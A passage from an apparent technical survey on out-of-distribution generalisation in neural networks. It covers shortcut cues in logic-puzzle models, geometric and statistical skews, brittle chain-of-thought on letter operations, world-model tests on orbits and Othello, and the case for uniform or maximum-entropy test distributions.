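Training on both kinds of puzzle together brought accuracy on the mixture to 95.6–99.9%, depending on depth. Zhang and colleagues then changed label-first sampling slightly, so that true queries tended to have more alternative proofs. Although adding the second distribution to training had fixed the failure on that distribution, the same model's accuracy on this third one fell to 65.8% at depth 4 and 55.2% at depth 6.

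### Cues that stand in for the rule

A model can reach 95% or more without learning the rule that determines the answer by using simpler properties that correlate with it, such as the number of rules in a puzzle. Adding a rule can make a query provable but never unprovable, so puzzles with many rules are more often true. Under rule-first sampling, 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules are true, compared with 92.7% of those with 80. A learner that only counts rules can therefore do much better than chance. Zhang and colleagues call such a quantity a *statistical feature*. The number of rules is a statistical feature under both sampling methods and under the uniform distribution, but the strength of the correlation differs, so a model that relies on it makes errors when the sampling changes.

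To test whether BERT used this cue, they built a balanced version of the rule-first data, in which half of the puzzles with each number of rules, up to 80, are true. On the balanced puzzles, the original model's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3% at depth 6, but only from 99.9% to 99.0% at depth 0, so the cue matters mainly for puzzles that are harder to solve by reasoning.

Training on the balanced data raised accuracy on label-first puzzles at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%, still far below the 99.0% of a model trained on such puzzles. Other cues remain. A query is also more likely to be true when there are more facts, and less likely when the rules are longer, because a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one.

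Could one remove all the cues? If a share $p$ of the puzzles with some value of a cue are true, and $p$ is above ½, a balanced set can keep only a share $2(1-p)$ of them. One therefore has to generate

$$\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many puzzles as one wants to keep. Of the rule-first puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, which gives a factor of about 5.5. Restricting them further to an average rule length between 2.65 and 2.75 raises the share to 97.5% and the factor to 20. With exactly 58 rules as well, the figures are 99.1% and 56. Balancing the number of rules alone already took 5.6 million puzzles, and extending it from 80 rules to 110 would have taken about 56 million.

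Complete balance is impossible because the full text of a puzzle is also a cue, and it determines the label. The cues worth removing are those that are easier to learn than the rule itself, but there is no list of them.

Zhang and colleagues rejected uniform sampling over all puzzles. More than 99.99% of puzzles sampled this way have 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so a data set of ordinary size would contain almost no small ones.

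### Geometric and statistical skews

The logic study shows that networks use cues even when the correct rule is available. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, had already worked out two reasons for this in a simpler setting. Their standard example is a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs that mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand. Its accuracy drops when the backgrounds are swapped.

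Earlier explanations assumed that an animal's shape doesn't fully determine its class, or that shape is harder to learn than background. Nagarajan and colleagues show that linear classifiers can still fail when neither is true. In their tasks, a linear function of the shape features classifies every example correctly, and these features have the same distribution in training and testing. The background takes one of two values in training, independently of shape within each class.

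The first reason is a *geometric skew*. Suppose a single number describes an animal's shape. It is +2 for most cows and −2 for most camels, but +½ for the rare cows and −½ for the rare camels that are hard to recognise. The background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Few photographs have an unusual background, so the hard animals in the training set all happen to appear on their usual one. The *max-margin classifier* is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Gradient descent with the usual classification losses approaches this classifier when a linear rule can separate the data.

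With shape alone, the hard animals require a weight of 2, because $2\times\tfrac12=1$. Using the background as well is cheaper. The weights 0.8 for shape and 0.6 for background have a total length of only 1, and they satisfy every constraint:

- A hard cow on grass scores $0.8\times\tfrac12+0.6=1$.
- An ordinary cow on sand scores $0.8\times2-0.6=1$.

But a hard cow on sand scores $0.4-0.6=-0.2$, and the classifier calls it a camel.

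The general result depends on $r$, the length of the shortest weights on shape that classify the unusual backgrounds with the required margin, divided by the length needed for the whole training set. In the example, $r$ is ½ divided by 2, or ¼. If the background feature is ±1 in training, its weight in the max-margin classifier lies between $1-2\sqrt r$ and $1/r-1$. The lower limit is 0 for the example but 0.8 when $r$ is 0.01. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the required length grows with the number of training images for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more hard cases, but they don't prove it.

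A *statistical skew* can mislead gradient descent even without hard animals. Let shape and background both be ±1, with shape always equal to the label and background equal to it with probability $p$. The max-margin classifier now ignores the background. With weight $w$ on shape and $s$ on background, the exponential loss (a close relative of the usual one) is

$$e^{-w}\big(p\,e^{-s}+(1-p)\,e^{s}\big).$$

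When $s$ and $w$ both start at zero, the first step increases $s$ by $2p-1$ times as much as $w$, or 0.8 times for $p=0.9$. For any $w$, the loss is lowest at $s=\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\approx1.1$, so $s$ settles there. The background then becomes less important only as $w$ grows, and $w$ grows logarithmically with training time. After 1,000 units of time, $s$ is about 17% of $w$, and after a million it is still 8%. Nagarajan and colleagues prove the same logarithmic rate for all tasks of the kind they study that have no geometric skew.

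They isolated this effect in neural networks by changing only how often each image appeared. A control set contained every image twice, once with a cue that matched the class and once with one that didn't. The second set repeated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Both sets had the same distinct images, so a lookup table would learn the same from either. Yet networks trained on the second set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue's strength and its correlation with the class. This happened with a fully connected network on digits and with a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10.

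Simply repeating the images with unusual backgrounds would correct the statistical skew but not the geometric one, because copies add no hard examples.

A cue can also be invisible to the people who prepare the data. In one experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most training photographs of cats and dogs blue and a few green, regardless of the animal, and tinted all test photographs green. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least about 20%. They trace this to a correlation, invisible in the images, between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels. In a second experiment, they added a coloured line to CIFAR-10 images, with the same brightness for all classes. Making the line brighter in testing lowered accuracy by at least 27%.

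For linear classifiers on restricted tasks of this kind, the theory also shows that training doesn't lead to reliance on the background when neither skew is present. This result doesn't cover deep networks, or tasks like the logic puzzles, where the rule is far from linear.

### Chain of thought under shift

BERT had to answer each puzzle in one pass. Later language models write out intermediate steps first, and applying a rule step by step might make them rely less on cues. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They used an artificial task so that they knew exactly what was in the training data.

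Each input is a short string of letters and a list of operations. "Rotate" moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and "shift" moves the first letter to the end. The model has to write the string after the first operation and then the final answer. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch. They report 100% exact matches for the full chain of steps and answer on the combinations of operations that occurred in training.

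When training included three of the four ordered pairs of operations and the test used the fourth, two shifts in a row, the intermediate steps were all correct, but only 0.01% of the final answers were. The model had seen each operation in each position, but never one shift followed by another. The training data had the same kind of gap when one of the four combinations of two bits was withheld, and there Transformers tended towards the minimum-degree function.

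The opposite pattern appeared when training included only "rotate, then shift" and the test asked for "shift, then rotate". All final answers were right, but all intermediate steps were wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the trained procedure still leads to the correct answer. With a third operation, for which order matters, both the steps and the answers were wrong every time.

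For example, a model trained only on "rotate, then shift" was given the string HUSP to rotate twice, which should give back HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC for the first step, but then shifted that string to get HFCU. The second instruction had always been a shift in training, like the frozen bits in the experiments on Boolean functions, so the data did not determine what the model should do when that instruction changed.

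The results were similar when string length varied. After training on four-letter strings, the models had no exact matches on strings of two, three, five or six letters. Given a five-letter string, one model produced a four-letter answer.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on data of this kind. Before fine-tuning, both gave random answers to the task. The table shows the percentage of exact matches afterwards.

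| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in fine-tuning | 100 | 100 |
| New combination of known operations | 8.5 | 0.01 |
| One operation instead of two | 0 | 0 |
| Three operations instead of two | 0 | 0.26 |
| 5% noise in the query | 32.3 | 10.0 |
| 30% noise in the query | 1.1 | 0.2 |

These numbers mean different things. If a noise symbol replaces one of the letters, nobody can recover the original, so part of that loss may be unavoidable. If an operation never occurs in training, no learner can know what its name stands for. The results on new combinations and other lengths are more informative, because a person who understood the two operations could handle both easily. But even in those cases, the training data are compatible with other rules.

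Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution. In support, they argue that, for a loss between 0 and 1, the test risk is at most the training risk plus twice the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, plus a sampling term. That sampling term is for a function fixed in advance, although the model is trained on the sample. The queries with new combinations, lengths or noise symbols never occur in training, so the distance is 1 in each case and the bound is at least 2, which is above the maximum loss. The bound therefore can't explain why some shifts do more damage than others. It is also only an upper limit, and a model with the correct rule would make no errors at any distance.

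*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, from January 2026, reports a more favourable result with a different kind of training. A Transformer trained on problems of one to four steps solved longer ones, in tests that went up to 11 steps. The fine-tuned models above were trained only on two-step problems. This may account for part of the difference, since examples with varying numbers of steps provide some evidence about how the answer depends on that number. The comparison can't settle the matter, because the task and the training method were different too.

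### Orbits and board games

The failures in all these experiments can be counted as wrong answers. A model can also fail more subtly, by predicting well but learning something other than the law behind its data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (July 2025) developed a test for this, using simulated planets as its main example.

A Transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens from ten million simulated solar systems, predicted planetary positions in new systems almost perfectly. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation that the predictions account for, was above 0.9999. Under Newton's laws, a planet's future motion depends only on its *state*, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

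The test involves fine-tuning the model on a small data set whose labels are a simple function of the state, and repeating this with many different functions. A model that represents the state should extrapolate in similar ways for inputs with similar states, but this model often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

The model was then fine-tuned on the strength of gravity in 10,000 solar systems, and a program searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of galaxies. The program found five different formulas, several of which didn't depend on distance at all. For a comparison model that received the true state as input, the search found the correct law each time. The individual formulas probably mean little, because such a search will return something odd for any inaccurate predictions. But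 if the model had used a single wrong law, the search should have found the same formula all five times.

Similar experiments used the board game Othello, where the state is the position on the board. Models trained on 20 million games chose legal moves about 90% of the time. On the test, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model, a trained Transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The same network without any training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves made it worse at distinguishing boards in new tasks.

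The likely reason is that different boards can have the same legal moves. When researchers fine-tuned a model to output the board, it often produced one that was wrong in places but had exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The model could predict the next move largely without distinguishing such boards.

These tests show which of several equally accurate functions a model has learned. They don't strictly measure OOD generalisation, because they change the task as well as the inputs. The scores also had some predictive value, since models with better scores did better when fine-tuned on other properties of the board, such as which player had more pieces.

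Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on planets to the design of the model in *From Kepler to Newton*. The original Transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, which started as a random vector. Neighbouring intervals were therefore initially no more related than distant ones, and the model had to learn from the data which intervals were close together. It learned this only partly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear function to read the coordinates from the released model's token vectors, $R^2$ was about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud.

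In a simplified task with one coordinate, they measured how the error of this map depends on the number of intervals $V$ and the amount of data $D$:

$$1-R^2\ \propto\ \frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}} .$$

Doubling the number of intervals therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to get a map of the same quality. Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers makes the map unnecessary, but small errors then accumulate over a long prediction. Adding noise to the inputs during training reduced this problem.

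With these two changes the model predicted orbits by fitting an ellipse to all earlier positions, as Kepler had done. A third change led to Newton's law. The next position of a planet follows approximately from the last two:

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t)\approx 2\,\vec r(t)-\vec r(t-\Delta t)+\vec a\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\vec a$ is the acceleration due to gravity at the current position. When Liu and colleagues let the model attend only to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit an ellipse to a long history, and they report that it represented the force instead.

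Kepler's rule and Newton's law give the same predictions for every undisturbed orbit, so no amount of such data could distinguish them. Their predictions would differ for a planet knocked off its ellipse halfway through, because a model that fits one curve to all the positions would still be using those from before the disturbance. As with the product network for parities, changing the architecture determined which rule the model learned. The three changes are fairly general, but choosing a short memory is easier for someone who already knows that Newton's law needs only a short one.

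### When accuracies rise together

High accuracy in training has so far mostly been a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere, but the two can improve together. In the logic study, balancing the number of rules helped on label-first puzzles and also raised accuracy at depth 6 on the original rule-first puzzles from 95.5% to 97.0%.

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, found both patterns in a single experiment. They varied how much a network changes its internal features during training by multiplying the network's output by a factor $\beta$ and adjusting the loss to match. With a large $\beta$, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the labels, so the features stay close to their random initial state. A small $\beta$ forces the features to change substantially.

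They trained an image network called VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on three collections:

- New CIFAR-10 images.
- CIFAR-10C, which has the same classes but adds 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and motion blur.
- CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes. For this test, they kept the network's features and trained only a new linear classifier on top of them.

Stronger feature learning improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy improved until $1/\beta$ reached about 0.1 but dropped sharply around 1. Choosing $\beta$ by accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, whether clean or corrupted, would have produced features that were much worse for the new classes.

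Chou and colleagues explain the drop by the shape of the clouds that the images of each class form in the network's last layer. If a cloud has radius $R$ relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and extends in $D$ dimensions, the ease of separating such clouds is roughly

$$\frac{1+1/R^2}{D}.$$

In VGG-11, very strong feature learning widened the clouds for CIFAR-100 classes. Going from $R=1$ to $R=2$, for example, lowers this number by more than a third. In a ResNet, the number of dimensions grew instead. The features may have become so specialised in ten classes that they no longer separated others well.

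Of the two comparisons, only the corrupted images are a case of covariate shift, because the CIFAR-100 test uses new labels. On the corrupted images, the accuracies did rise together. It seems to matter whether a shift leaves the useful cues intact. Fog makes every feature of an image harder to see but doesn't turn a sign of one class into a sign of another. Swapping the backgrounds of cows and camels makes the background point to the wrong animal, so it lowers accuracy most for the models that relied most on the background.

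Broader training data can also remove a failure, and sometimes a small addition is enough. Zhao and colleagues found that their models quickly learned new combinations of operations once about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data contained them. They also improved results on new lengths by joining the four-letter training texts and cutting them into segments, which varied the effective length, instead of padding each text. However, these changes address gaps that are already known. In the logic study, training on a mixture of both kinds of puzzles worked well on both, but a small change in the sampling was enough to create another gap.

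Some work on larger models is more encouraging. Zhao and colleagues cite recent studies in which language models generalised reliably when the training and test distributions shared an underlying structure. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* mentions others in which models combined information scattered over their training data and applied the result to new tasks, which purely local imitation of the training examples could not achieve.

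### What follows for frontier models

Zhao and colleagues report that model size made no qualitative difference to the results of their chain-of-thought experiments, in which the largest model had 14 billion parameters. As they increased the size, they kept the training data equally narrow, with the largest model fine-tuned on one task. The experiments show that extra parameters don't supply information the data lack. But frontier models differ from small ones in both size and breadth of training data, and we can't predict the effect of a much broader distribution from an experiment that varies only size.

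The fine-tuning results have a similar limit. The names of the operations were arbitrary, so the pretrained models could learn their meaning only from the narrow data. The experiment therefore tested how a model generalises from fine-tuning on one template, not whether the same model could rotate and shift letters if the instructions were in plain English.

Frontier models are also harder to assess because their developers mostly don't disclose the training data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't measure the distance between training and test distributions for such models. A puzzle far outside a small model's training data may be common in a large model's. If a frontier model solves every logic puzzle from the 2022 study, it may have learned the rule, or it may have seen so many kinds of puzzles that the cues it uses work for all the puzzles in the study.

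Failures are easier to interpret than successes. If the label follows from the input and a model reliably gets it wrong, the model isn't applying the correct rule to that input, whatever its training data contained. A good test uses inputs on which the rule and the likely cues give different answers, such as logic puzzles with many rules and a false query. A model that succeeds on these inputs isn't relying on the cues the tester thought of, but it may be relying on others. Testing whether a model generalises beyond its training distribution requires knowing what that distribution left out, and for most frontier models only the developer can check this.

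## The case for a maximum-entropy test distribution

A developer who must judge a function before any test inputs exist has to choose a *reference distribution*, the test distribution on which the function must do well to count as learned. One proposal is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy, which is the uniform distribution when the input space is finite and there are no other constraints. A rule for $x_1x_2x_3$ on 20-bit strings would then pass only if it is right on nearly all of the roughly one million strings. The proposal restricts only the test distribution, so the learner may train on any data, and for parities the best training data can be far from uniform.

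### Coverage

With the 0-1 loss, a function's uniform risk is the share of all inputs on which it is wrong, so a function with low uniform risk is wrong on few inputs and one with zero uniform risk is the target itself. Low or zero risk on copied strings guarantees neither, because the wrong rule $x_{11}x_{12}x_{13}$ has zero risk on them.

The coverage argument is that a score on uniformly random strings depends on the function and not on redundancy in the data. On these strings, using bit 11 in place of bit 1 doesn't help, so the copied-bits learner scores only 50%. It has a 99% chance of making at least one mistake on seven such strings, while the correct rule makes none on a test of any length.

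Some shortcuts still work on uniform strings, but only because of the target itself. For example, the majority of three bits equals the first bit on 75% of uniform strings, because that bit's Fourier coefficient is ½. A learner that always returned the first bit would score 75% on uniform strings whatever its training data, but could score anywhere from 0% to 100% on other test distributions. A good score on uniform strings doesn't prove that a model has learned the target, because shortcuts such as counting the rules in a logic puzzle also predict the answer under the uniform distribution.

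The argument assumes that all inputs matter equally, which is often false. The AND of all 20 bits is true on only one string, so a function that returns "false" whatever the input has a uniform risk of about one in a million. A function that is wrong on every copied string and right on all others still scores 99.9%, even though it is useless to someone who needs it for copied strings. Someone who will only see copied strings loses nothing by using $x_{11}x_{12}x_{13}$.

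### The worst diverse distribution

Another argument holds even if some inputs matter more than others. If any test distribution is allowed, a model that gets one input wrong can have a risk of 1, because the distribution can put all its probability on that input. Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, therefore allow only test distributions with high entropy. They want to measure performance on varied natural inputs, not on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause an error. They also cite earlier experiments in which high entropy in the training and test data strongly predicted OOD generalisation.

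For a limit $g$ on the entropy gap, in nats, they define the *distributionally diverse risk*, or DD risk, as

$$R_{\mathrm{DD}}(h;g)=\max_{D:\;H(D)\,\ge\,H(U)-g}R_D(h),$$

where $U$ is the uniform distribution. With $g=0$ the only permitted test distribution is $U$, and the DD risk is the uniform risk. As $g$ grows, the permitted distributions become more concentrated, until single inputs are allowed.

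For the 0-1 loss, one can work out the worst distribution exactly. Let $r$ be the uniform risk of $h$, so that $h$ is wrong on a share $r$ of all inputs. Suppose a test distribution puts total probability $q$ on those inputs. Its entropy is highest if it spreads $q$ evenly over the wrong inputs and $1-q$ evenly over the others, and its entropy gap is then

$$q\ln\frac{q}{r}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-r}.$$

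The DD risk is the largest $q$ for which this gap is at most $g$. It depends only on $r$ and $g$, and for a given $g$ it rises with $r$ until it reaches 1.

The main theorem of Loukas and colleagues assumes that training reaches the same expected error $\varepsilon$, below ½, whatever distribution $D'$ the training inputs come from. Under this assumption, a uniform $D'$ minimises the highest DD risk that any function with that error under $D'$ can have, for every $g$. A developer could therefore choose the training distribution without knowing how concentrated the test inputs will be.

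Suppose, for example, that the first of 20 bits is 1 in 90% of training strings and the other bits are uniform. A function with a training error of 5% could be wrong on half of the strings that start with 0, or a quarter of the cube. With uniform training strings, the same training error always covers 5% of the cube. At this training error, with $g=0.1$, the DD risk can reach about 46% after training on the biased strings but only 17% after training on uniform ones. The same problem can arise with any non-uniform distribution, since the errors may all lie where training inputs are rare and so take up a larger share of the space than their training probability.

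### Is equal error a fair comparison?

One of the theorem's three premises is the 0-1 loss, which matters because it depends only on how many inputs a function gets wrong. With a squared loss, a few very large errors could be worse than many small ones.

The theorem also assumes no inductive bias in the learner, because it covers every function with training error $\varepsilon$, including functions that no real learner would return. A product network trained on strings with one set bit finds the correct parity, so its DD risk is zero for every $g$. The theorem still assigns a high worst case to this training distribution, because other functions fit the same strings and are wrong almost everywhere else. Loukas and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that the theorem is less relevant when unlabelled test inputs are available.

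The premise of equal error is the hardest to accept, because concentrated data are easier to fit with a fixed number of examples. After 5,000 examples, a lookup table that guesses on unseen strings has an error of about 0.4% when trained and tested on copied strings, but 49.8% when trained and tested on uniform ones. Uniform training still gives the table a slightly lower error over the whole cube, where the table trained on copied strings is wrong 49.95% of the time. This is because the table's error over the cube depends on how many different strings its training data contain, and uniform draws produce the fewest repeats.

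The result reverses for a parity of 10 bits out of 100. The method that looks for correlations between single bits and the label finds none in uniform strings, but it can identify the parity from a few thousand biased strings, and its DD risk is then zero.

This can happen to strong learners too. Pérez-Guijarro constructs a class for which no efficient learner can use uniform data. The construction starts with functions that look random to anyone without a secret key, which exist if one-way functions do. Each function is then changed on a few fixed strings so that their labels are the bits of its key. A 128-bit key requires 128 such strings. About 1,200 random draws from these strings include all of them with 99% probability, and a learner that has the key can compute the function everywhere. A uniform sample would need about $2^{121}$ draws to contain even one of them.

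Pérez-Guijarro also proves a result for *regular* classes, in which a sample with more distinct inputs is always at least as useful as one with fewer. If some training distribution is enough to learn such a class for a uniform test distribution, then uniform training is enough too.

However, this definition of regularity is extremely strict. Suppose training and testing both use a single fixed string. A learner that repeats the training label is always right, so regularity requires a learner trained on any *other* single string to predict that label just as well. One label must therefore determine all the others, which means a regular class contains at most two functions for each string length. Parities aren't regular, because a thousand copied strings never identify the target even though thirty uniform strings almost always do.

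So the case for training on uniform data depends on the learner and the class. The case for testing on uniform data is separate and rests on a bound on the DD risk.

### What a uniform score guarantees

Loukas and colleagues give a simple upper limit on the DD risk of any function with uniform risk $r$, again for the 0-1 loss:

$$R_{\mathrm{DD}}(h;g)\le\min\left\{\frac{g+\ln 2}{-\ln r},\; r+\sqrt{\frac g2}\right\}.$$

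Both parts come from simplifying the exact formula for the entropy gap. The gap is at least $q\ln(1/r)-\ln 2$, which follows from its tangent at $q=½$, and at least $2(q-r)^2$, by Pinsker's inequality. Setting each bound equal to $g$ and solving for $q$ gives one of the two limits.

The table shows what a uniform error of 0.1% guarantees. The second column gives the share of the input space that a test distribution with the given entropy gap covers if it is uniform over part of that space.

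| Entropy gap $g$ (nats) | Share of the space | Upper limit on DD risk | Exact DD risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.07 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.245 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.005% | no guarantee | 1 |

The failure at a gap of 10 nats is real, not an artefact of a loose bound. A test distribution that is uniform over a share $s$ of the inputs has an entropy gap of $-\ln s$. If the predictor is wrong on a share $r$ of the inputs, a test distribution uniform over those inputs has a gap of $-\ln r$, which is permitted whenever $r\ge e^{-g}$, where $g$ is the largest gap allowed. The risk on that distribution is 1, so the DD risk stays below 1 only if the uniform risk is below $e^{-g}$.

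The copied strings have an entropy gap of 10 bits (6.93 nats), so a function with a uniform error of 1/1,024 can be wrong on every copied string and right on all the others. Ruling this out requires a uniform error below 1/1,024. Testing the function on about 3,100 uniform strings without finding a mistake would establish that with 95% confidence.

At this gap, even a function with a much smaller error can have a high DD risk. Suppose a function is wrong on one of the million strings. A test distribution can put 55% of its probability on that string, spread the rest evenly over the cube and still have 10 bits of entropy. The function's DD risk is therefore 55%. A minimum entropy excludes tests that consist of a single string, but it permits tests in which one string appears more than half the time, which few people would call diverse.

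Limiting the probability of each input would avoid this. If no input has more than $e^g$ times its uniform probability, the density-ratio bound limits the risk to $e^g r$. At $g=1$ and $r=0.001$, that is 0.27% instead of 22%.

The requirement also gets harder to meet as inputs get larger. If an input consists of 10,000 independent bits, each nearly a fair coin with an entropy of 0.99 bits, the entropy gap is 100 bits. A guarantee would then need a uniform error below $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$, which no feasible number of test strings could establish. Loukas and colleagues call this a curse of dimensionality and conclude that a model can't be expected to be robust to every diverse distribution unless the gap stays bounded.

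They checked the bound on a small problem where they could measure entropy. The inputs were points in a square, with labels that depended on which of four randomly placed bell curves was highest at each point. For each of 35 such tasks, they trained networks on 100 to 10,000 uniformly sampled points, then built bad test distributions by starting with the misclassified points and adding others to raise the entropy. The test error always stayed below the bound, and the number of training points needed for a low DD risk rose sharply with the gap. But their procedure only approximates the worst distribution, so the true DD risk may have been higher than they measured.

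*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) describes a more general weakness of any worst-case standard. Some test distributions are harder or noisier than others, and these determine the worst-case score. Two functions can therefore get the same score even if one does better on every other distribution. One remedy the thesis mentions is to also require that no other function does at least as well on every distribution and better on some.

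### Simpler proofs

Researchers also use the uniform distribution because they can prove more about it. Different parities are uncorrelated on uniform strings, which makes the Fourier expansion possible and gives a short proof that noisy averages contain almost no information about a hidden subset. *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* compares a learner who sees only these averages to a treasure hunter with a box that gives a true hint with probability $2^{-100}$ and a random one otherwise. Detecting such a weak signal takes about $2^{200}$ hints. The essay also notes that this result, unlike hardness results based on cryptography, needs no unproven assumption.

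Positive results are also easier to get under the uniform distribution. Blum, Furst and colleagues (1993) proved that an efficient learner with membership queries can do slightly better than guessing on any DNF formula when inputs are uniform. They describe this as the first positive result for general DNF formulas in polynomial time in a non-trivial model. Kharitonov had shown, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient learner exists in the same model for constant-depth circuits, a class that contains DNF formulas. So some classes, but not all, are learnable under the uniform distribution.

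Such results can matter even when the inputs aren't uniform. *Lifting uniform learners via distributional decomposition* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2023) shows how to turn any PAC learner for uniform inputs into one for another distribution $D$. The method divides the cube into *subcubes*, each of which fixes some bits and leaves the rest free, so that $D$ is nearly uniform within each one. The original learner then runs separately on every subcube, and a decision tree selects which of the resulting functions to use on a given input.

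The running time depends on how complicated $D$ is. If a decision tree of depth $d$ can compute the probability of every string, and the original learner needs $m$ examples, the running time is polynomial in the string length and $(md)^d$. With $m=1{,}000$, $(md)^d$ is four million for a tree of depth 2, but about $8\times10^{26}$ for depth 7. For some distributions, the method also needs random examples from a subcube that it selects.

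Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2025) remove the need for such requests in *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning*, using an approach that doesn't learn $D$ first. Their theorem also works for base families other than the uniform distribution, with an overhead that depends on how complicated it is to write $D$ as a mixture of distributions from the family. That weakens the case for treating the uniform distribution as special.

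The decomposition into subcubes works badly for copied strings. Changing any single bit of a copied string produces one that isn't copied, so the only subcubes inside the set are its 1,024 individual strings, and running a learner separately on each amounts to a lookup table. The theorems also assume that training and test data come from the same distribution $D$, so they don't show that a learner that succeeds on uniform strings will be robust to a distribution shift.

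Convenience also isn't evidence that the uniform distribution is the right standard. In the comments on the parity essay, its author doubts that the proof extends easily to other settings, because the proof relies on parities being orthogonal on Boolean inputs. A theorem that holds only because bits are independent may be of little use for understanding inputs such as photographs, where neighbouring pixels are nearly always similar.

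### Ignorance about future inputs

The name "maximum entropy" comes from a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Under this principle, someone who knows a few facts about a distribution, such as some averages, should assume the highest-entropy distribution consistent with those facts. Any other choice would build in information that the person doesn't have. With no facts and a finite number of inputs, the principle gives the uniform distribution.

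One justification for testing on the uniform distribution is that it minimises the worst-case log loss. Suppose someone must assign a probability to each of $N$ inputs in advance, and incurs a loss of $-\ln p$ when an input with assigned probability $p$ occurs. The uniform distribution gives a loss of exactly $\ln N$ whichever input occurs. Any other distribution assigns some input a probability below $1/N$, so its worst-case loss is higher.

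Jaynes's maximum-entropy principle supports a uniform test if the developer knows nothing about future inputs, but a developer with training data usually knows something. Suppose the developer has seen many copied strings and expects the averages of $x_1x_{11}$, $x_2x_{12}$ and the other such products to stay at 1. These averages can all be 1 only if every string is copied, and the highest-entropy distribution over copied strings is the copied-bits distribution itself. If the developer instead expects averages of 0.98, the principle gives the distribution that copies each bit with probability 0.99. The principle therefore gives uniform strings only if the developer doesn't expect the copying to continue.

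Mansour and Schain (2001), in *Learning with Maximum-Entropy Distributions*, studied learning under the maximum-entropy distribution with given averages for single attributes and pairs of attributes. Under some technical restrictions, they found an efficient algorithm for learning DNF formulas in which each variable occurs at most once. They extended it to formulas without negations in which each variable occurs at most $k$ times.

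Constrained maximum-entropy distributions can also be used to test trained networks. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) matched these distributions to simple statistics of the training data, such as means and covariances, and left everything else as random as possible. Networks did well on them early in training but lost this ability later. Belrose and colleagues take this as evidence that networks learn simple statistics before more complicated ones. A developer who judged networks only by these distributions would prefer a partly trained network to the finished one.

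Maximum entropy over *inputs* is different from maximum entropy over *functions*. A uniform distribution over inputs makes every string equally likely to appear in the test but does not constrain the labels. A uniform prior over all Boolean functions makes each label an independent fair coin toss, so a learner that uses this prior can do no better than chance on inputs it has not seen.

Testing on uniformly distributed inputs is consistent with rejecting a uniform prior over functions. In fact, a learner has to reject that prior if it is to pass a uniform test after seeing only part of the cube. The Bayesian learners that favour simple functions do start from a uniform distribution, but over programs or network parameters, which makes their prior over functions very uneven. A general appeal to ignorance doesn't determine whether the starting distribution should be uniform over functions,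 programs or parameters.

### Reweighting non-uniform data

Training inputs are rarely uniform in practice, and Loukas and colleagues consider two remedies. One is to reweight the data towards the uniform distribution, with weights $w(x)$ proportional to $1/D'(x)$. This requires estimating how likely each training input was.

Large weights make the weighted training loss unreliable, because a few rare examples then determine the result. Loukas and colleagues prove a bound that shows the trade-off. For $m$ examples, weights between 0 and $\beta$, and a loss between 0 and 1, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

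$$R_U(h)\le \hat R_w(h)+(\beta\lambda\mu+L_w)\,W+2\beta\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}+\sum_x\big|U(x)-w(x)D'(x)\big| .$$

Here $\hat R_w(h)$ is the weighted training loss. The constants $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $L_w$ limit how fast the loss, the learned function and the weights can change, and $W$ is the average distance between a sample and the distribution it comes from. The last term measures how far the weighted data are from uniform. Raising the cap $\beta$ reduces this term but increases the two before it. With a million examples and $\delta=1\%$, the square-root term alone is 0.61 for a cap of 100 and 0.06 for a cap of 10. For copied strings, the last term is at least 0.999 for any choice of weights.

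In the problem with points in a square, Loukas and colleagues drew training points from a bell curve around the centre, so few fell near the edges. Reweighting reduced both the uniform risk and the DD risk, and it still helped with larger training sets.

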